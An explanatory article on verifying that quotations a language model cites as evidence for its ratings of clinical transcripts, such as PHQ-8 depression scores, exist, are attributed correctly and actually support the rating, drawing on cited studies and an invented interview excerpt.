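# Checking whether the evidence a language model cites supports its ratings of clinical transcripts

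## How a language model rates a transcript and cites evidence

A clinical transcript is the written record of a psychiatric interview, a therapy session, a medical visit or a chat with a mental-health app. To compare these conversations, researchers turn them into data by rating them. They write a codebook of definitions and scoring rules, and a rater reads the transcript and rates it on each item in the codebook. The rating may be a number (how severe is the insomnia?) or a label (did the therapist offer reassurance here?).

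For most of the history of this research, trained people rated the transcripts, and the work was slow. Coders using the experiencing scale, a seven-point measure of how deeply a client engages with feelings in therapy, typically need upwards of 20 hours of training and then about two hours for each 50-minute session, according to *Exploring the application of large language models in coding the experiencing scale* (Yim, Muran and colleagues, 2026). Yim and colleagues gave ChatGPT the scale's definitions, a few rated examples and an instruction to rate as an expert would, then compared its scores with expert ratings of 79 transcripts. An efficient configuration reached an intraclass correlation (an agreement coefficient for numerical scores, where 1 is perfect) of 0.67 for the most common level in a transcript and 0.71 for the highest. The transcripts came from the scale's own manual, so they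 may have been in the model's training data. *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025) tested a model without worked examples on interviews with people at risk of schizophrenia, and the model's agreement with human raters was similar to their agreement with one another.

If a model gives only a number, a reader has to reread the whole transcript to check it. Many researchers therefore also ask the model to justify its rating with cited evidence, which can be quotations, turn numbers or a short summary. The prompt in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (2025), for example, has the model decide whether a depression symptom was present in the last two weeks and list the key utterances behind the decision. A grounding check is any test of whether the cited evidence exists in the transcript and supports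 the rating.

### The PHQ-8

Studies in this area often measure depression with the PHQ-8, the eight-item version of the Patient Health Questionnaire. Its items cover loss of interest or pleasure, low mood, sleep, tiredness, appetite, feeling bad about oneself, concentration, and moving very slowly or restlessly. *Reading Too Much Into It?* (2026) reprints the mood item as "Feeling down, depressed, or hopeless". The sleep item includes sleeping too much as well as too little.

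Respondents report how often each problem has bothered them over the past two weeks. *PHQ-8 Days* (Dhingra, Kroenke and colleagues, 2011) converts days to points: 0 or 1 day ("not at all") scores 0, 2 to 6 days ("several days") scores 1, 7 to 11 days ("more than half the days") scores 2, and 12 to 14 days ("nearly every day") scores 3. The total runs from 0 to 24, and the usual screening cut-off is 10, where the band for moderate symptoms begins.

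The PHQ-8 leaves out the ninth item of the older PHQ-9, on thoughts of death and self-harm, which changes little. In *Equivalency of the diagnostic accuracy of the PHQ-8 and PHQ-9*, Wu, Levis and colleagues (2019) pooled 54 studies with 16,742 participants and found a correlation of 0.996 between the two totals. A score at the cut-off of 10 is a screening result, not a diagnosis. In *The PHQ-8 as a measure of current depression in the general population* (2009), a large American telephone survey, about half of the 17,040 respondents who scored 10 or higher met the questionnaire's own criteria for major depressive disorder.

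The PHQ-8 is a self-report questionnaire that asks how often a person has had each symptom. A model that rates a transcript on it in effect answers for that person, using only what they said in the interview, and people seldom tell an interviewer how many nights they slept badly.

### One excerpt and four questions

In an invented four-turn excerpt, an interviewer asks (turn 1), "So you've been having trouble sleeping most nights?" The participant answers (turn 2), "Last winter, yeah, I barely slept. These days it's maybe one bad night a week." The interviewer asks (turn 3), "And your mood?" The participant replies (turn 4), "My sister's the one who feels hopeless. I'm mostly just tired." A model rates the sleep item 3 ("nearly every day") and cites "I barely slept" as evidence.

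Based on this excerpt, the rating should be 1, because one bad night a week makes about two in a fortnight, and two days score one point. The quotation describes last winter, well outside the two-week window. A psychiatrist noted the same mistake in one case when reviewing the output of *DepressLLM* (2025), a model that estimates depression from people's accounts of their lives. It had misread past symptoms as current. Two other phrases in the excerpt could also mislead a model. "Hopeless" is a word from the mood item, but here it describes the sister, and "most nights" is the interviewer's phrase, which the participant then corrects.

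Someone who wants to check the sleep rating can ask four separate questions about it.

1. Does the quotation exist? It does. The three words stand in turn 2 exactly as the model gave them, and a simple text search will find them.
2. Does the quotation support the rating? It does not. A quotation supports a rating when, read in context and with the codebook, it is enough to justify it, and the participant's next sentence is counter-evidence.
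3. Is the rating correct? That takes a standard from outside the citation, such as the participant's own questionnaire or the scores of trained raters. If the participant marked 1 for sleep, the model is two points too high.
4. Did the quotation lead the model to the rating? The output cannot settle this. The model may have taken its 3 from the interviewer's "most nights" and attached the participant's words afterwards. Researchers use the word faithfulness for the property in question: the cited evidence was what produced the rating.

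Support and correctness are the two properties people most readily confuse, because in easy cases they coincide. Four versions of the sleep rating show that a rating can have one without the other. In the table, "correct" means the rating equals the participant's own answer on the form.

| | Rating correct | Rating wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Quotation supports the rating** | The model rates 1 and cites "These days it's maybe one bad night a week". The participant marked 1. | The model rates 1 and cites the same words. The participant marked 3, having played the problem down in the interview. |
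| **Quotation does not support the rating** | The model rates 1 but cites "I barely slept". The participant marked 1. | The model rates 3 and cites "I barely slept". The participant marked 1. |

Even careful checking of the quotations won't expose the error in the upper right-hand cell, because the transcript itself is misleading. In the lower left-hand cell, the score is right but the cited evidence doesn't support it. A study that only compares scores will count this as a success, but a clinician who opens the citation to see why the model chose 1 will find a line about not sleeping.

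The correctness of a rating clearly needs its own check, as *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) shows. Lin combined 11 open models with different prompts, answer formats and scoring rules to make 880 "raters", and had them all score the same 189 interviews on the PHQ-8. The choice of model accounted for 30.0% of the variance in total scores, and stable differences between the participants for only 10.5%. One participant's own answers added up to 5, yet half of the raters put that person at or above the cut-off of 10. Raters on opposite sides of the cut-off cannot both be right about the person, though each might well find a genuine line in the transcript to cite.

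Small changes to the instructions changed the results substantially. When Lin told the models to rate only symptoms that the participant explicitly reported, and to treat unmentioned ones as absent, the median share of participants flagged fell by 27 percentage points. When Lin gave the models only the interviewer's speech, their scores still ranked participants slightly better than chance. Follow-up questions contain information about the answers that prompted them, so a rating can draw on turns that the model never cites.

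### Measures of agreement and accuracy

Cohen's kappa is the agreement between two raters beyond what chance alone would produce. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* gives the general form:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of cases on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For scores on an ordered scale, researchers often use quadratic weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size. A disagreement between 4 and 0 therefore counts sixteen times as much as one between 1 and 0.

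Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. Recall, which clinicians call sensitivity, is the share of truly positive cases that the rater flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR / (P + R), so it is high only when both are high.

Two of Lin's models illustrate why one number is rarely enough. Among 100 people like those in the study, 30 would screen positive on their own questionnaires. Qwen2.5 7B, in its typical configuration, would flag 24 people, 16 of them correctly, and miss 14 of the 30, for a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.53. Mistral 7B would flag 80 people and miss one of the 30, for a precision of 0.36 and a recall of 0.97. Their F1 scores are close, at 0.59 and 0.53, and they rank people from less to more depressed about equally well. But a clinic that switched from Qwen to Mistral would more than triple its referrals.

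Recall and precision also apply to a grounding check. If the check is meant to find unsupported ratings, these become the positives. Recall is then the share of unsupported ratings that the check flags, and precision is the share of flagged ratings that are unsupported.

### A real output format

Chen, Mau and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 rate medical visits, and they include the full prompt in *Conversation as Measurement in Clinical Encounters*. They used transcripts of 439 visits, totaling 134 hours, with three ear, nose and throat specialists and one radiation oncologist. For 245 of the visits, they also had 273 questionnaires, which patients had typically filled in shortly before seeing the doctor. Each questionnaire has ten items about voice, cough or swallowing, each scored from 0 (never) to 4 (always). GPT-5 had to infer the patients' answers from the conversation alone.

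The prompt specifies what the model must return for every item. The right-hand column below shows the invented sleep rating in the same form, with a turn number instead of the clock time.

| Field | What the prompt requires | The sleep rating |
|---|---|---|
| Score | A whole number from 0 to 4, or null if the transcript has no information relevant to the item | 3 |
| Explanation | One or two sentences | The participant describes barely sleeping. |
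| Quotation | Verbatim, at most 20 words, with a separate entry for every relevant mention | "I barely slept" |
| Speaker | Patient or clinician | Patient |
| Timestamp | Hour and minute | Turn 2 |
| Evidence strength | None, weak or strong | Strong |

The speaker field helps prevent a clinician's suggestion from being mistaken for a patient's report, and the timestamp lets a human checker go straight to the passage. The word limit keeps quotations short enough to check at a glance, but it also makes it easy to cut context needed to judge whether they support the rating. In the sleep example, the limit didn't require any cuts, because all fifteen words of turn 2 would have fitted.

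The model grades the strength of its own evidence. "Strong" requires at least one clear, explicit and directly relevant quotation, while "weak" covers evidence that is indirect, ambiguous or only partially relevant. The format accepts scores with weak evidence, so it allows ratings that the quotation may only partly justify.

The sleep rating is wrong by two points, although it breaks only one rule in this specification. The model was required to include every relevant mention, and it left out "one bad night a week". A program that checks only the output cannot detect the omission. The order of the fields also matters. A model that fills in the form from top to bottom writes the score before the quotations, although it may have already picked out passages in its reasoning.

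Chen and colleagues have the model return null when a transcript doesn't mention a symptom, whereas the rule Lin tested scores an unmentioned symptom as 0. Returning null represents missing information more accurately but reduces coverage, the share of cases that get a usable rating. GPT-5 returned null for 63.0% of the 2,730 questionnaire items. On the voice questionnaire, nulls were most common for social and emotional items, such as feeling left out of conversations, and less common for concrete ones, such as being hard to hear.

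One author then spent about 13 hours checking all 120 items from 12 pairs of transcript and questionnaire, and judged every one supported. Of these items, 79 were nulls, for which "supported" meant that the transcript lacked enough evidence for any score. The other 41 were scores, and for those the author asked whether the transcript contained evidence for the score. That is a looser test than asking whether the quotation the model cited was enough, and only one person did the checking.

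The same 41 scores agreed much less well with the patients' own answers. Quadratic weighted kappa was 0.467, and the average error was 1.1 points on the five-point scale. Over all the items that GPT-5 scored, kappa was 0.508 and the average error was 1.0, and the model tended to understate what patients had reported. These results are real examples of the upper right-hand cell of the earlier table, where the transcript supports a rating but the questionnaire contradicts it. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the gap to what patients leave unsaid, but they cannot separate that from overcautious scoring by the model.

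In a different task, they had GPT-5 list the questions that clinicians and patients asked each other. They report that 93.3% of the strings it extracted matched the transcript exactly, ignoring capitalization. That figure does not apply to the quotations the model cited for its scores.

In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a similar format on chatbot conversations. They followed 299 American adults who used Ash, Slingshot AI's mental-health chatbot. To find out which therapeutic techniques Ash used, they cut the transcripts into segments of six chatbot turns and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 judge each segment against 11 categories, such as cognitive reappraisal (helping someone re-examine a thought) or grounding exercises. For each category, the model decided whether the technique was present and gave its confidence and a supporting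 quotation.

The labels went through several tests. A second model, GPT-5.4, labelled 660 of the same segments. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.648 for cognitive reappraisal to 0.884 for communication coaching. Chance agreement was high for empathic validation, which was present in 613 of the 660 segments. Two raters who assigned that label at random at that rate would agree on about 87% of the segments. The models' kappa for it was 0.733. When Claude Opus 5 labelled the same segments twice, it made the same decision 97.2% of the time. Hull and colleagues then used the labels to train smaller classifiers, and three clinical psychologists judged 55 excerpts without seeing the classifiers' verdicts. At least two of the three agreed with the classifiers on 41 of the 44 excerpts marked as containing a technique and on all 11 marked as lacking one.

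All five authors have ties to Slingshot AI. Hull, Zhang and Stamatis are current or former employees, Arean holds advisor shares, and Malgaroli has received a research grant from the company. They therefore have an interest in labels that show the chatbot delivering recognisable therapy, which makes the blind review by clinicians the most valuable of these tests. But the tests check only the labels, not the quotations. Two models can agree that a segment contains grounding even if one of them cites a sentence that does not show it. Outside readers cannot check the quotations either, because the authors have not released the transcripts.

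## Checking that the quotation is in the transcript

Whether the quotation exists is the easiest of the four questions about the sleep rating to automate. The check takes only a text search, without a second model or clinical judgement, and a program can run it on every quotation in a study. *Spec 053* (2026), a design note from an open-source project that scores interviews on the PHQ-8, describes one such check and includes its code. It lists the effects its developers expect, such as slightly fewer quotations per item, but gives no measured error rates.

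In this project, a language model picks out quotations for each of the eight items, and in one mode the program uses them to retrieve reference examples for the scoring. An invented quotation can therefore distort the score. In the developers' example, a participant reports feeling okay lately, but the model returns "I feel hopeless and worthless every day". Earlier versions of the program accepted such quotations without checking them.

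### The procedure

A full check takes five steps.

1. Normalise the quotation and the transcript in the same way, so that harmless differences disappear. *Spec 053* converts variant Unicode forms of a character to a standard one, straightens curly quotation marks, deletes invisible characters, replaces tags for non-verbal sounds such as laughter with a space, reduces each run of spaces or line breaks to a single space, and puts everything in lower case.
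2. Test whether the normalised quotation is a substring of the normalised transcript, that is, whether its characters occur there in one unbroken run.
3. Record every place where it occurs, with the turn number and the speaker.
4. Compare these with the turn and speaker that the model gave.
5. Accept the quotation if everything agrees. Otherwise reject it or flag it for a person, and decide what happens to the rating that rested on it.

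How much to normalise is a matter of judgement. *Spec 053* leaves punctuation unchanged, so a model that copies the invented excerpt as "Last winter yeah, I barely slept" fails the check because the quotation is missing a comma. Replacing punctuation with spaces in both the quotation and the transcript would make this quotation match, but apostrophes should stay, since without them "we're" becomes "were" and "I'll" becomes "ill". A plain substring test also ignores word boundaries, so the one-word quotation "happy" matches inside "unhappy". The program should require a match to begin and end at the edge of a word.

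These details can determine whether a program accepts or rejects many quotations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had fourteen models answer clinical questions with verbatim quotations from practice guidelines, and counted exact matches separately from matches that needed normalisation. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 23.9% of quotations matched only after normalisation removed differences in case, symbols and formatting, while none from Gemini 3.8 Flash needed it.

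A failed match does not prove that the model made the words up. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) describes a substring check on 5.4 million quotations about plants and animals, of which 90.1% matched. About 246,000 failed because they came from a different database field from the one the program searched, and others failed because of how the database stored quotation marks. The same thing can happen with interviews if the model reads a tidied transcript and the program searches the raw one.

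### Why near matches are risky

Fuzzy matching accepts a quotation that is close enough to some stretch of the transcript. One common measure of closeness starts from the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other:

similarity = 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer string)

Suppose a participant says "I don't feel hopeless" and the model cites "I do feel hopeless". Deleting three of the original's 21 characters (the n, the apostrophe and the t) produces the citation, so the similarity is 1 − 3/21 = 0.857. The quotation passes a threshold of 0.85, although it reverses what the participant said.

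*Spec 053* includes an optional fuzzy mode with this threshold, but it calculates the score a little differently, using the partial_ratio function from the RapidFuzz library. This function compares the quotation with stretches of the transcript of the same length and keeps the best score. Here the stretch is 18 characters long and 15 of them match, which gives 0.833, so the quotation narrowly fails, but only because it is short. A quotation of L characters that has lost only an "n't" scores about 1 − 3/L, so it passes if it has at least 20 characters. For example, "I do have trouble sleeping", cited from "I don't have trouble sleeping", scores 0.885. Raising the threshold to 0.9 only raises that minimum to 30 characters. Longer quotations give a reader more context, but they also make a lost negation harder to detect with this kind of score.

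The developers leave the fuzzy mode off by default because it can accept paraphrases. Other projects are more lenient. In *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (2026), Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues asked three open models to estimate anxiety and depression from short speech samples and to cite keywords from the transcript. They counted a keyword as present if it matched exactly or if its partial ratio exceeded 80 out of 100. Even the "hopeless" quotation would pass at that threshold. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system for judging the novelty of research papers, accepts quotations with a score above 0.6.

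Fuzzy matching is still a good way to find the source of an altered quotation. *Understanding before verifying* (2026), which concerns citations in research papers, tries an exact match, then a substring match, then word overlap, to tie each of the model's sentences to a real sentence in the source. Fewer than 0.1% of the sentences had no match. A transcript tool could also display the source sentence instead of the model's version. A clinician checking the evidence for a high mood rating would then read "I don't feel hopeless" and see the mistake. The tool can also list the words that differ and send any difference in a negation, a number or a time expression to a person.

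### Ellipses, joined turns and short quotations

Models sometimes shorten a quotation with an ellipsis, and a plain substring test rejects the shortened version. Zhang and colleagues accept it if the fragments on either side of the ellipsis appear in the source in the same order. They require at least two fragments of ten or more characters and ignore shorter ones. At most 7.3% of any model's quotations passed only because of this rule, and for most models almost none did.

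The rule may be reasonable for guidelines, but it is too lenient for interviews. Applied to the whole invented excerpt, it would accept "I barely slept … I'm mostly just tired" as evidence for the sleep item. Both fragments appear in the excerpt in that order, but the ellipsis removes the participant's statement that these days it is one bad night a week. The rule would also accept "I barely slept … every day … I'm mostly just tired", although nobody in the excerpt says "every day", because the phrase has only nine characters and the program doesn't look for it. A safer rule for transcripts would check every fragment, however short, require all of them to come from one turn, and show the reader the omitted words.

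Quotations can also run across turns without an ellipsis. If a program joins the turns into one string and drops the speaker labels, "most nights? Last winter, yeah, I barely slept" will count as a match, even though the first two words are the interviewer's. Searching each turn separately prevents this. When the evidence lies in two turns, the model should cite two quotations.

Very short quotations match in too many places. "Yeah" may occur two hundred times in an hour's interview, so finding it proves almost nothing, and the program needs the turn number to locate the quotation. If the model gave a turn number, the program checks only that turn. If it gave none and the quotation occurs more than once, the program should flag the quotation as ambiguous rather than pick the first occurrence.

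### Speaker and turn

A quotation can match the transcript exactly and still be attributed to the wrong person. In the invented excerpt, the interviewer says "having trouble sleeping most nights", and the phrase would pass the substring test even if a model cited it as the participant's words. The function in *Spec 053* checks neither speaker nor turn, so it would accept the phrase if the text it searches includes the interviewer's turns.

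The table shows how five quotations fare if the model attributes each of them to the participant in turn 2.

| Quotation | Substring search | Search with speaker and turn |
|---|---|---|
| "I barely slept" | Found | Accept |
| "having trouble sleeping most nights" | Found | Reject: turn 1, interviewer |
| "I'm mostly just tired" | Found | Flag: right speaker, but turn 4 |
| "one bad night per week" | Not found | Flag: turn 2 has "a week" |
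| "I can't sleep at all" | Not found | Reject: no similar passage |

The quotation in the top row passes every test, although it does not support the rating of 3.

Besides labeling who said each quotation, a speaker check needs a rule for whose words count as evidence. Chen and colleagues' output format lets the model cite either the patient or the clinician, so a model could correctly attribute the phrase about most nights to the interviewer and still use it as evidence of a symptom. For a self-report scale like the PHQ-8, the obvious rule is to count only the participant's words. When the participant answers a full question with just "yes", as people often do, the program should keep the question beside the answer so that a reader can see what the participant agreed to.

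Speaker labels can also be wrong, especially if software assigned them. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of thought disorder, a program used speaker labels to remove the clinicians' speech, and the researchers then checked the result by hand.

Both checks depend on keeping each passage's location through every processing stage. *A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments* (Spencer, 2026) split crew logs from simulated Mars missions into short passages and stored the source document and starting character of each. The passages lost the date and log type, which were in each document's header. A transcript tool that lost its speaker labels this way would no longer be able to distinguish questions from answers. Stored positions also help human reviewers. *EviDx* (Zeng, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) required exact substrings from written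 clinical cases and highlighted each one in the original text for the physicians who audited them.

### Rejected quotations and private logs

When a quotation fails the check, *Spec 053* deletes it and continues. If none of a participant's quotations survive, it records an error but by default continues without evidence, so that the study does not lose the participant. A stricter setting stops the assessment instead. *OpenNovelty* goes further and withdraws a judgement that a paper lacks novelty if it cannot find a quotation on which the judgement rests.

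For clinical ratings, withdrawing or flagging the score is better. Otherwise, a score whose only quotation has failed looks like any other score in the data. Asking the model for a replacement quotation encourages it to keep the score and find a sentence that fits. A study that allows retries should report how many quotations failed the first time.

The program also needs a log of failures. The most useful entry would be the rejected quotation beside the nearest passage, but that would put patient text in the log. *Spec 053* therefore logs only the questionnaire item, the lengths, the counts, and hashes of the quotation and the transcript. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it cannot simply be turned back into that text. The developers cite the licence of DAIC-WOZ, a restricted collection of interviews, as a reason for this caution.

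Hashes protect short quotations only weakly, because anyone who has the log can hash "i barely slept" and a million other likely phrases and look for matches. Mixing a secret key into the calculation prevents this. People reading the log still can't tell why a quotation failed, so someone with permission to read the transcripts has to rerun the failed checks and find out.

### Errors in the transcript itself

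All these checks compare the quotation with the transcript, not with what people said. The two are the same in a typed chat, but a typist or a speech recogniser writes the transcript of a spoken interview and can make mistakes. A quotation can therefore match the transcript exactly and still differ from what the speaker said.

The usual measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words in a careful human transcript. Loweimi and colleagues measured rates of 8.6% to 10.1% for three versions of Whisper, OpenAI's recogniser, on recordings that 111 people in Scotland made at home. *Reading Between the Lines* reports rates of 21.3% for Whisper and 14.5% for WhisperX, an extension of it, on a set of recordings with clinical annotations.

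A lost "erm" and a lost "not" count equally in these figures. In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) had two clinicians compare 298 misrecognised patient utterances with the correct versions and judge whether each error changed their understanding of the patient's condition. Most often it did not, and the word error rate was a poor guide to when it did. The clinicians agreed on only 79% of the utterances (kappa 0.54), and their disagreements were mostly over whether an error had no impact or minimal impact.

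Speech recognition loses or adds negations often enough to matter. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, ran Whisper on 272 simulated medical consultations. Even with clean audio, 19% of the consultations had at least one clinical finding that was negated in either the human transcript or Whisper's but not both. Loud background noise, like that in offices, cafeterias and traffic, raised this to about 40%. Mild background noise of the same kind raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points, but it doubled the share of the resulting clinical notes that GPT-5.2 rated unsafe, from 13.6% to 27.2%.

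Jiang and colleagues tested a safeguard in which a model audits the draft note and a program discards every quotation that is not an exact substring of the transcript. Under loud background noise, it reduced the share of unsafe notes only from about 40% to 33%. In one of their examples, a patient says "I don't see that larger circular rash" and the transcript omits "don't". In another, the speech recogniser adds "I take Metformin" (a diabetes drug) to a patient's description of an aching ankle. A substring test could not have caught either error, because the false words are in the transcript.

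Interviews built around a questionnaire may be especially vulnerable to transcription errors because they depend heavily on short answers. In *InterView-C*, Schrottenbacher, Hammerla and colleagues (2026) tested nine speech recognisers on 27 German survey interviews against hand-corrected transcripts. Every system missed at least 13% of the one-word lines, most of which were "yes", "no" or a point on a scale. WhisperX recovered 93% of the negation words, and the weakest set-up recovered 76%. The rates may differ for clinical interviews or other languages, but a PHQ-8 interview consists largely of the same kinds of answer.

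Their results also show that settings greatly affect the amount of invented text. When Whisper's large model processed whole recordings, including the long silences while the other person spoke, it inserted 24.5 passages per hour that were at least five words long. WhisperX ran the same model on only the stretches where it detected speech, and the rate fell to 1.0 per hour.

Transcripts can omit quiet speech. In *WhisperD* (2025), a study of people with dementia, Whisper returned nothing for some low voices and made up text when it could not recognize what the speaker said. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) reports that four dictation systems left out 26% to 32% of whispered words, while the others left out at most 3%. In one of the four, most of the loss came from a separate component that detects when someone is speaking. Relaxing its settings cut the share of missing words from 32.2% to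 5.7%.

Listening to every recording again would take too long, so researchers should return to the audio for passages where a single misheard word would change the rating. These passages include one-word answers to symptom questions, anything about self-harm, and quotations whose meaning depends on a negation, a number or a length of time. They also include text that the speech recogniser placed in a long silence, and sentences that fit badly with the text around them. A recording with heavy noise or a very quiet speaker may need a new transcript.

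If the transcript has timestamps, a text search for an exact quotation also finds the second of the recording where it was said. For altered quotations, McCammon (2025, *TimeStampEval*) used fuzzy matching to find a few candidate passages and had a language model choose among them. This improved accuracy by up to 50 percentage points in tests on a long congressional transcript.

Words that the recogniser left out are harder to find, because no quotation contains them. If a participant's quiet "no" is missing, the model may return null for the item or rely on the interviewer's question. A checker can find such omissions only by listening to the audio where a question has no recorded answer, or where someone speaks but the transcript has no text. Outside researchers often cannot do this. Schrottenbacher and colleagues, for instance, share their corrected transcripts on request but withhold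 the audio to protect the participants.

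## When a quotation supports a rating, and how plausible ones fall short

"I barely slept" passes every check described so far, but it does not justify a sleep rating of 3. A quotation supports a rating only if it justifies that rating when combined with the context needed to understand it and the codebook rule that turns its meaning into a score.

"One bad night a week" supports a rating only when read with the interviewer's question, the participant's "These days", and the PHQ-8's scoring rule. By itself, the phrase could refer to a noisy neighbour. The question, which is about sleep, and "These days" show that it means poor sleep, about once a week, at present. Under the scoring rule, that frequency scores 1, so the quotation supports a rating of 1 and cannot support a 3.

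### Origins of the definition

The best-known test of whether a source supports generated text comes from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google (2021). In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, they call a sentence "attributable to identified sources" if a typical listener would agree with it when it is prefaced by "According to this passage, ...". The listener first has to work out what the sentence means in its conversation. In their example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system answers "25 years old". The listener then has to check the full claim that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. A passage that gives only his date of birth and the album's release date is enough to support that claim, because the listener can calculate his age from the two dates.

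For the sleep rating, the test sentence would be "According to the participant, sleep was a problem on at least 12 of the last 14 days." A reader of turn 2 would not agree with that sentence. Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to apply the test strictly, without adding their own assumptions. A sentence failed if any part of it lacked support in the source, or if it misled by omitting important context.

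*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model trained to support its answers with quotations from web pages. The software let the model quote only exact strings from the source, so it could not invent quotations. Human raters judged separately whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether it was supported, meaning the evidence was "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". On a set of factual questions, the best version met both standards 80% of the time. The remaining answers failed at least one standard even though their quotations were genuine.

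An answer can pass one of the two judgements and fail the other. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that does, and quoted a page to that effect. The raters found that the quotation supported this reply, but that the reply did not answer the question. When asked on what day the pubs ran dry in a poem, GopherCite gave a date in 1977 and quoted a verse with no date in it. The second kind of failure is the one to expect from a model that rates transcripts, which may give a believable score and quote a passage that does not support it.

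GopherCite's raters also had to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false. Rashkin and colleagues' test does not consider whether a statement is true, and that is the better rule for clinical ratings. If a participant played down a problem in the interview, a checker who had seen their questionnaire might, under GopherCite's rule, reject a rating that follows from the transcript.

### Grades of support

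A yes-or-no verdict hides differences that matter to whoever corrects the rating. *Peerify* (2026), which checks reviewers' claims about research papers, uses "partially supported" when a paper supports only a qualified or incomplete version of the claim, such as when a reviewer writes that a method beats all its rivals and the paper shows that it beats most of them. *Understanding before verifying* treats partial support as a minor error. It reserves "major" for sources that are unrelated, discuss the topic without stating the claim, give different values, or state the opposite.

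Four grades are enough for clinical ratings. The table applies them to four quotations that a model might cite for a sleep rating of 3. The first two quotations are newly invented.

| Grade | Quotation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | "I haven't slept through once this past fortnight" | Gives the problem, the period and the frequency |
| Partial support | "I'm sleeping really badly at the moment" | Gives a current problem but no frequency |
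| No support | "I barely slept" | Concerns last winter and leaves the past two weeks open |
| Contradiction | "These days it's maybe one bad night a week" | Puts the frequency at about two days, when a 3 needs 12 |

Each grade applies to a quotation and a rating as a pair. The quotation in the bottom row contradicts a rating of 3 but fully supports a 1. The quotation in the second row would fully support a simple label of "sleep problem present", so making a rating less specific can often turn partial support into full support.

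*Peerify* uses one label, "not supported", both for claims that the paper contradicts and for claims whose content is demonstrably missing from it. A clinical check should label contradictions separately because they call for a different correction. The score probably has to change if the cited words contradict it. If they only fail to support it, a better quotation may exist elsewhere in the transcript, and if none does, the model should return null.

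Quotations that fail to support a rating are hard to spot because they are usually on topic. In *Attribution Gradients* (2025), a student reviewed excerpts that a program had extracted as evidence for claims. Nearly all the misclassified excerpts were broadly relevant to the claim but lacked specific evidence for it. A passage is relevant if it bears on the question, but it counts as support only if it is sufficient, meaning that it settles the question.

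Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, use the term "citation laundering" for an overstated claim that seems credible because it cites a real, relevant source. They list five ways a claim can go beyond its source: it can turn an association into a cause, a possibility into a certainty, a part into the whole, a dated statement into a current one, or a range into an exact number. In one of their examples, an answer gives exactly 2 as the number of people someone with Ebola infects, citing a source that gives a typical range of 1.5 to 2. All five have counterparts in clinical ratings. For example, a participant who says they can't concentrate in meetings has not reported trouble concentrating in general, and one who says they "might be a bit depressed" has not reported depression.

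### What a rating asserts

A rating combines several claims, and a quotation must support all of them to support the rating. A 3 on the PHQ-8's mood item means that low mood is present, that it is the participant's own, that it falls within the past two weeks, and that it occurs nearly every day. Some codebooks also require that nothing else, such as a physical illness, explains the symptom better.

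The following quotations are all plausible at first glance. Three come from the invented excerpt, and the others are new inventions.

| How it falls short | Words cited | Cited for | What the transcript shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same topic, different criterion | "I'm mostly just tired" | Low mood | The participant is answering a question about mood, but tiredness is a separate item |
| Negation | "lost interest in things" | Loss of interest | "I wouldn't say I've lost interest in things" |
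| Another person | "feels hopeless" | Low mood | The participant is describing a sister |
| Past episode | "I barely slept" | Poor sleep | This was last winter |
| Missing frequency | "My appetite's gone" | Appetite, score of 3 | The participant never mentions how often |
| Hypothetical, joking or acted | "I'm worthless and everyone knows it" | Feeling bad about oneself | The therapist has asked the participant to speak as their inner critic |
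| Cut before its qualification | "I can't concentrate on anything" | Poor concentration | "... when the kids are home. At work I'm fine." |
| Illness or medication | "I'm shattered by noon" | Tiredness as a symptom of depression | "... since they doubled my tablets" |

Some of these failures resemble citation errors in research papers. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) collects incorrect citations from published work, and its categories include a source that says the opposite, a wrong number, a wrong entity and evidence for only part of the claim.

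**Presence.** Software for reading medical records has long handled negation. The ConText algorithm, as *ContextD* describes it, starts by treating any condition named in a record as real, recent and the patient's own. It changes one of these defaults only if it finds a trigger phrase such as "no signs of" or "ruled out" in the same sentence. Many mentions don't fit these defaults. In hospital records for 43 patients, *ClinicalBench* (2026) found that 15.7% of mentions were negated, uncertain, historical or otherwise did not assert a present condition.

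Searching within a sentence for a word that reverses its meaning works less well for conversation, where that word may come from the other speaker. A participant may answer "Have you lost interest in things?" with only "God, no." The opposite mistake is to treat every hedge as a denial or a doubt. Many people hedge when they report low mood, as in "I suppose I've been a bit low." The most common error of *ClinicalBench*'s own classifier was to mark a condition as only possible because a word like "likely" appeared nearby, when physicians read the same note as asserting the condition.

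A participant who says "feels hopeless" may be describing someone else. The speaker check from the previous section does not catch this, because the participant did say the words, so the checker also has to establish whom they describe. *Beyond Negation Detection* (2025) gives conditions that belong to someone else their own category in a prompt for labelling medical records, with the example "Her mother has breast cancer." In speech, the person being described was often named several turns earlier. After ten minutes of talking about a sister, a participant may refer to her only as "she", or leave out the pronoun too, as in "Hopeless, most days."

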